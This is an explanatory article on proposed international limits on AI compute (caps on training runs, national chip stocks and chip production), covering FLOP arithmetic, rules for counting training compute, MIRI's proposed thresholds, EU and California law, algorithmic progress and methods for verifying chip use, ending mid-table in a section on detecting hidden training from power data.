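# Limits on AI compute: capping training runs, national stocks or chip production

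## The three quantities and how they are connected

Limits on AI compute are proposed international rules that would restrain AI development by restricting the computing power ("compute") behind it. Governments could cap any of three quantities. A *run cap* limits the total computation a developer may use to train any one model. A *stock cap* limits the total AI computing power in one country, or attributed to it. A *production cap* limits the AI computing power that chipmakers may manufacture each year. No agreement on any of these caps exists as of December 2026, so the evidence about them comes from proposals, technical studies, data on chips and the record of older arms treaties.

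Proposals to limit AI target computing power because it is easier to control than the other inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one party's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. Chips are physical goods, so a government can deny someone access to them far more easily. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, in big data centres that draw a lot of electricity. Computing power is also easy to quantify, and a small number of firms dominate several steps in making the chips.

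This argument fits limits on national stocks and chip production better than caps on training runs, because inspectors can find and count chips and factories. A training run is an activity that lasts a few months, and a hall full of chips can look much the same from outside whether they are training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions. Sastry and colleagues also list ways controls on compute could fail. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less, some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them.

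### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end chips meant for data centres, and advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from any controls.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Developers add up FLOP to measure how much computation went into a model. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. The two are easy to confuse, but FLOP is like distance and FLOP/s is like speed. A cap on training runs limits the total FLOP used in a run, a cap on national stocks limits the combined FLOP/s of a country's chips, and a cap on chip production limits how much FLOP/s the world can add in a year.

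Chips differ greatly in speed, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is approximate, partly because speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The H100 figure assumes 16 bits, and the chip runs about twice as fast with 8. FLOP/s ratings also leave out memory and the links between chips, which affect performance.

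Chips do three main kinds of work for AI. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data, typically by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Inference is running a model to do a job, whether for a customer or for the developer's own staff. These categories overlap somewhat, because reinforcement learning uses inference to produce the model's huge number of attempts. The drafters of a cap on training runs would have to specify which stages count, because a cap on pre-training alone would leave developers free to put more computation into reinforcement learning.

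### Two identities

Simple bookkeeping ties the three quantities together. The first identity concerns the stock:

**stock next year = stock now + chips acquired − chips retired**

All the terms are in H100-equivalents. A country acquires chips by making or importing them, openly or secretly. It retires them when they fail, or when newer chips do so much more per unit of electricity that the old ones are no longer worth running. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, so the chips acquired are the chips manufactured. A production cap therefore limits how fast the world's stock can grow, but it does not determine which countries get the chips. It also does not stop growth immediately. For example, if a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, retires 1 million a year and has its acquisitions held at 4 million a year, it will have 13 million a year later.

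The second identity concerns a single training run:

**FLOP of a run = chips used × speed per chip × utilisation × duration**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down during a run. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable round number.

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need a hundredth as many, about 325 at the H100's rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (the rounded speed of 10^15 used above gives 322). The table extends the calculation to a longer run and to a hypothetical country with 10 million H100-equivalents.

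| Size of run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | H100-equivalents needed for 270 days | 90-day runs that a stock of 10 million could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 110 | 31,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 11,000 | 310 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million | 1.1 million | 3 |

A run cap limits how much computation goes into one model, but not how much a country has in total. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents could do about 300 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days. Under a run cap of 10^26 FLOP, no single 90-day run could use more than about a third of one percent of its chips. The rest would stay free for inference, experiments and hundreds of other runs under the cap. A stock cap of 10 million H100-equivalents would limit the country's total, but the country could still put every chip into one run. Over 90 days, that run would use about 3 × 10^28 FLOP,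 or 300 times as much as the run cap allows.

The second identity also shows how far a developer can trade one factor for another. In theory, a developer with too few chips can train for longer instead, since a run that lasts three times as long needs only a third of the chips to reach the same total compute. If utilisation halves, the developer needs twice as many chips.

### Why very long runs do not pay

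Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of a developer's money. A run largely commits the developer to the methods and chips available when it started, while better ones keep appearing. Past a certain length, the developer would do better to start later with the improved methods and chips and finish on the same day.

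Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date, for a fixed budget. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress (better methods and data, which get more out of each FLOP) is about 3× a year, and that chip performance per dollar improves by 1.35× a year. Together, these mean that waiting a year to start training gains a factor of about 4. A run that lasts *d* years has to start *d* years before the release date, so it gains in proportion to *d* but loses a factor of 4.05^*d* by using older methods and chips. The ratio *d* / 4.05^*d* is largest when *d* is 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.72 years (8.6 months). That is Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. By the same formula, a two-year run would produce a worse model than a three-month one.

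Developers have been getting closer to the limit. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training times at the frontier were growing by about 1.4× a year. At that pace, they would reach nine months around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants to use more compute in a run needs more or faster chips, so the size of the largest run depends more closely on the size of the stock.

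The nine-month figure depends on the assumed rates of progress. At the top of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, 6× a year, the same formula gives under six months. If only hardware improved, it would give more than three years. An agreement that slowed AI progress would therefore weaken the reason for keeping runs short. A government with a small hidden stock of chips might also not care about efficiency. About 2,600 H100-equivalents running for three years would reach 10^26 FLOP, though the model would be outdated by the time it was finished.

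### Four formulas for setting the number

Besides choosing which quantity to limit, the parties need a formula for how much each of them may have. Four are common. A *freeze* holds each party at its level on a given date. A *parity ceiling* gives every party the same maximum, whatever it has now. A *fixed ratio* sets the parties' maximums in a constant proportion, such as 5 to 3. *Headroom* lets a party grow by some margin above its present level.

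Suppose that country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 2 million (both figures are invented). The formulas would then allow them very different stocks:

| Formula | Country A may have | Country B may have |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's level | 10 million | 2 million |
| Parity ceiling of 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, with A at 10 million | 10 million | 6 million |
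| Headroom of 20% | 12 million | 2.4 million |

None of these rules requires Country A to give up anything it already owns. Country B's allowance varies fivefold between them, and most of the bargaining would be about that column. The formulas also overlap. A freeze is the same as headroom of zero, and it is also a fixed ratio, set at whatever the proportion was on the day of the freeze (here 5 to 1). Negotiators could apply any of the four formulas to training runs, national stocks or chip production, with quite different results.

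Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If that is right, it would be hard to persuade China to accept a freeze while the United States is ahead.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are the governments whose agreement would matter most, and neither has agreed to limit compute. In the weeks before their leaders met at the White House in September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for them to coordinate on slowing AI down. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both governments rejected the idea. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the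 same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Some in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States to protect its lead.

At the summit, the two sides only set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what information each side would have to share.

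Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's agenda on November 10, ahead of the leaders' next meeting. The dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it came with no commitment to slow development.

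Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise concerns how armies use AI and would not limit chips or training runs.

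The US restricts China's computing power unilaterally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few while China tries to build up its own supply. In the first identity, export controls reduce one country's "chips acquired" without its consent. The November measures also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anyone drafting a stock cap would also have to deal with rented chips, by deciding whether each one counts towards the country where it is located or the user's country. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20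 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is mainly about tariffs.

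## A limit on the largest training run

A run cap restricts only how many FLOP go into training a single model. Developers could still run finished models for as many customers as they like, test new training methods, and train any number of models that each stay under the cap.

What a finished model can do also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs and whether it has tools. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the limit on compute per attempt. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 scored much better with tools than without, although the training compute was the same. A run cap therefore restricts the raw model but not these gains. For ordinary users that is an advantage over the other two caps, because existing services could continue and even improve.

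### What counts as one run

Developers no longer train a model in a single run. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a new model took the computation below. The numbers are invented, except that generating synthetic data (training text written by another model) takes a quarter as much computation as pre-training, the ratio Epoch AI gives for Microsoft's phi-4. The "teacher" is a larger model from before the agreement, which the new model learns to imitate.

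| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Writing synthetic data with another model | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Test runs that the developer threw away | 1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

The model is legal if the count stops after reinforcement learning, and seven times over the limit if everything counts.

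*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed attempt to define which computation counts towards a training run's total. It proposes counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters (the numbers the model learns) or that produces training material tailored to that model's current state. It excludes work whose products another developer could reuse.

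Reinforcement learning counts under both tests, and the computation used to generate the model's attempts has to count along with the computation used to update the model. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for a good move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, so a rule that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

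Exempting reinforcement learning would also have left out the computation that raised capability fastest. According to Epoch AI, the extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also uses more computation to produce each answer. Epoch AI expected that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. At the time, developers were increasing the compute for this kind of training tenfold every three to five months.

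Sources disagree on whether the compute used to generate synthetic data should count towards a training run's total. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because developers can reuse synthetic data for other models, just as they can text written by people, and because auditors can hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. They acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests including it. The European Commission's later guidelines do include it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

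Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher, is a bigger gap. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation the teacher spends on producing outputs for the student. The European Commission's stricter guidelines also count the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A cap on training runs seems to need the stricter rule, because models from before the agreement would still exist, many of them far above the cap, and distillation is the obvious way to move their abilities into new models that stay under it. However, the stricter rule would also outlaw many harmless small models, since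 developers now use distillation routinely.

Later fine-tuning raises the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the EU guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That rule determines who carries the legal duties. It would work badly in a ban, because ten successive owners could each add 30% of the original compute and quadruple the total without any of them exceeding the threshold. California's law instead adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original count, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

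For merged models, Erben and colleagues would count the compute for a shared base once, then add what each branch used separately. They make an exception when a developer builds a new model out of several existing ones. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each become parts of one larger model, they would record 10^25, not 10^26, because the combination rarely has ten times the ability. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way but say there is no sign of anyone doing it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is stricter and counts all of the parts' compute once a developer has trained them together. It still counts models separately if they only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter.

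Both documents exclude discarded versions from the compute count, so a developer could train a hundred models up to the cap, keep the best, and report only the compute used to train that one.

Even if everyone agrees what to count, the total is only approximate. Inspectors can estimate it from the hardware (chips × speed × utilisation × time) or from the model's design, usually as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Across 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Forum allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20%. The Forum also counts every operation the same, whether the chip uses 16 bits or 8. Some experimental designs replace most multiplications with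 much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues estimate that this could cut the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. A treaty that counted only conventional floating-point operations would encourage developers to use such designs.

These conventions were meant for reporting laws, where being wrong by a factor of two rarely matters. Under a ban, an error that size could determine whether a model is legal or violates a treaty, and someone stands to profit from every exclusion. A workable cap on training runs would need stricter definitions than any of these documents contain, and a body able to revise them as training methods change.

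### Where MIRI would put the line, and why

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an example agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and an international body could monitor and pause them. People could keep using models of any size that predate the agreement, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could add exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

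MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that limiting capability directly would be better. But nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can, however, estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins.

MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is partly a guess, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The known "scaling laws" relate compute to how well a model predicts text, which is hard to translate into real-world abilities. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly. MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, and concluded that the limit should be far below them. The limit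 is a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). A 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that this is too little compute for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

A low limit is harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 FLOP run, but gives this little weight. Its agreement would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, though MIRI concedes that so small a cluster probably can't be monitored reliably. It is somewhat reassured that 16 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would need five years. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to keep hobbyists and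 ordinary computing out of the system.

### Legal thresholds that forbid nothing

Laws in the EU and California already set thresholds for training compute, but these are higher than MIRI's and serve a different purpose. The table lists both sets of thresholds, with the number of H100s needed to reach each one in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
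| 10^22 | 3 | MIRI's proposal | Declaration, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | 32 | MIRI's proposal | Ban on post-training above this |
| 10^24 | 325 | MIRI's proposal | Ban on training above this |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | EU AI Act | Duties for the provider |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | California's SB 53 | Duties for the developer |

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it may contest the presumption. California law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill,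 the law sets no particular standard for these documents. Developers that comply with these laws may train models of any size.

The exact compute threshold matters little when it only triggers a closer review, so regulators can get it somewhat wrong. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should be used only to pick out models that deserve this review, and that the review should inform what the developer has to do. The EU can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk based on other evidence. Under a cap, a run just below the limit goes ahead without further review, and if the limit is too high, the run may do harm before the cap is corrected. This difference explains most of the hundredfold gap between MIRI's proposed cap and California's threshold.

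The two purposes can even conflict. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 because officials could not examine so many models properly. That makes sense for a regulator with a small staff, but it would be perverse for a treaty meant to stop dangerous models, since the number of models near the threshold does not indicate how dangerous they are.

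### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

As algorithms improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If this progress makes each FLOP *g* times as effective every year, a run of *C* FLOP done *t* years from now will match a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP today. At threefold a year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP done two years from now will match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At sixfold a year, it will match one of 36 × 10^24 FLOP.

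The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the 2024 paper's data cover only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so they miss the reasoning models that came later. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a rate of about sixfold. They combined many benchmarks into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

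The MIRI post looks at how quickly others catch up with an ability that some model already has. For each level of ability, it takes the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them and measures how fast the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60×. Overall, the author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would lie between 2× and 200×, which the table shows is too wide a range to base a treaty on.

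| Progress per year | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 20× | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

The high estimates probably overstate how fast a cap would lose its effect. Small models catch up partly because they are trained on the outputs of large ones, through distillation and synthetic data. A cap would stop the supply of new large models, though developers could still use old ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that training compute no longer measures all the compute an ability requires, because reasoning models move part of it to inference. Many improvements also work best at large scale. Davidson (2026),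 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique is worth 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4× in a run of 10^25. If real techniques behave this way, rates measured at the frontier overstate how fast a low cap would lose its effect.

Other evidence suggests that the historical rates are too low. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations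 were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had.

A cap on training runs does not by itself slow algorithmic progress. That progress depends on experiments as well as ideas, and the essay *My picture of the present in AI* lists compute for experiments as one of its inputs. Developers barred from building bigger models would have an enormous stock of idle chips and a strong reason to use them to make small models better. Algorithms would also keep improving before the cap took effect. MIRI assumes that its agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and at a threefold improvement a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of three to nine in that time.

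### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. The article is mainly about whether developers should limit a different quantity, pre-training loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. He also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limits on the pace of its research. Total compute still matters a great deal, perhaps more than any other resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need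 it.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

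Within a day, LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. backslashN's example was Plan A, a proposal for an international pause under which developers would have to publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them is safe only if inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, clusters too small for anyone to watch may soon be big enough for dangerous use, or may be already.

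The user Vladimir_Nesov replied that the disclosure covers *most* of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest, such as Fable, could well have used more compute. Nesov guessed that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since have cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, matching that model today would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, but the compute used to train a typical Claude model still doesn't show how much the most dangerous abilities require. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, accepted more of the argument and concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

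The second reply seems the most accurate. The disclosure almost defeats the case for a cap at 10^26 FLOP, because such a cap would have left most of Anthropic's 2026 releases untouched. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would still have stopped any release that exceeded it, but its safety margin is smaller than it seemed. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a frontier model today, a legal run of 10^24 would be enough to match that model in about four years if training efficiency triples each year, or in a year and a half if it improves twentyfold each year. Cheating also takes far fewer chips than people had assumed, although 32,000 H100s running for three months would still be a large project to hide.

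### Lowering the cap, or limiting research

Lowering the cap by the same factor that algorithms improve would hold the permitted capability constant, but the cap would eventually become too low for anyone to enforce. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows a run on 325 H100s for 90 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the cap would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, which takes 36 H100s for the same period. At sixfold a year it would fall to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or nine H100s. At twentyfold it would fall to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a single H100 can do in 90 days.

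The parties would also have to agree on the rate, and the companies that the cap would restrain hold the best evidence about it. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, and ask whether the authorities could fund their own experiments to measure algorithmic progress. A treaty would need something similar. Even then, each cut would outlaw previously legal work, and governments would have to accept it based on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

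MIRI's agreement would address the cause by prohibiting research on better training algorithms and, to some extent, better data, so that 10^24 FLOP continues to produce roughly the same capability as at the start. Monitors would check runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP against a list of permitted methods and flag any newer ones. In theory this is the better solution, because the cap wouldn't need to be lowered to offset better methods. It also limits the damage from disclosures like Anthropic's, which are most damaging to Plan A because Plan A would spread new methods to everyone.

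A ban on research lacks the physical trace that made compute attractive to regulators, and a small team can do useful work with few chips. Nobody would monitor training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI also accepts the risk that illicit research could make runs that small dangerous. It expects the research ban to become harder to verify if AI systems that can do research on their own become widespread.

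An imperfectly enforced research ban would still help. If it cut algorithmic progress from sixfold to twofold a year, it would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6 for 10^24 FLOP to achieve what 10^26 does today, and occasional reductions in the cap could offset the remaining progress. Together, these measures would keep the limit effective for years longer, but not permanently. Inspectors would also have to establish which algorithm a run is using, which is harder than counting FLOP.

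## Checking what chips are being used for

To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors need to know what each chip has been used for. Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that the work an operator declares really ran as described and checking that the same chips did nothing else. The usual plan is for the operator to account for its chips' time and for inspectors to verify the entries. Inspectors can be reassured if the time left unaccounted for is too short to train a forbidden model.

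How much undeclared computing an agreement can tolerate depends on the cap. In the hypothetical country with 10 million H100-equivalents, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.3% of the chips, and one of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed cap, would use 0.003%. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for months. They expect monitoring devices outside the chip to suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP can tolerate almost none.

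### Re-running samples of declared work

The operator keeps a full record of each job, including the program, the data and the results. At first it gives inspectors only a *hash* of each record, a short string that would be different if the record were later changed. Inspectors pick some hashes at random, the operator hands over the matching records, and those jobs are rerun on chips that the inspectors trust.

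Random checks are good at catching widespread lying. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. Rarer lies take more checks to find. If each record covers the same amount of computation, hiding a 10^24 FLOP run in the country above would mean falsifying only 0.003% of them, and inspectors would need about 100,000 checks for the same 96% chance.

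The repeated work may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Hawkeye* that these differences can build up over a repeated training run until it produces a different model. Inspectors then have to accept approximate matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

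*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely solves this problem for inference. Repeated runs on unmodified software matched to the last bit as long as the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (how many requests the chips process together) stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the output of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Most of the information needed for the check rarely changes, so the operator would only have to log the batch size at each step, and the result would be a pass or fail. The experiments did not cover training.

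### Records of weights during training

Inspectors can check a training run using saved copies of the model's weights (its parameters). They pick two successive copies, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result is close to the second copy. A full series of copies also shows how long the run was, so inspectors can estimate its total FLOP. Researchers call this proof-of-learning. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake a record of training that never happened, and they list better tests for such fakes as an open research problem.

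Weight records also contain some of the operator's most valuable secrets, and they can't expose a run that nobody declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart, describes a secure processor that would help with undeclared runs. It would sit next to each AI chip and take its own snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

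### Monitoring network traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of everything that passes. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked. An operator could still train a model secretly inside the building, but would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record. The device would also change the timing of network messages and rewrite the parts that could carry hidden information. Inspectors would receive only hashes, and the operator could watch the same cable to confirm this. Nobody has built the device yet, but the designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

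Traffic between the chips themselves would reveal more. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample and comparing it with the traffic the declared work should produce. However, the fastest links are proprietary, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chip, so complete coverage would require redesigned hardware. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

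Scher and Thiergart think restricting the traffic is more promising than reading it. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the updates that chips in a large training run must constantly exchange. This would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about 230 days, though they would need 63 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Groups of that size would therefore suit a cap near California's reporting threshold, while MIRI's cap would require much smaller ones.

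### Power and utilisation

During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, update the model's weights and exchange the results, so their power draw rises and falls with each cycle, often about once a second. In 2026, several researchers tested whether software could recognise training from such signals, including when it was disguised as permitted work. An operator might also interfere with the measurements.

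*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. The chips' owner could tamper with these readings, so detecting training that the owner wants to hide requires special hardware to protect them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids that problem by using a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single power meter for a whole data centre.

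| Test | What the researchers measured | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
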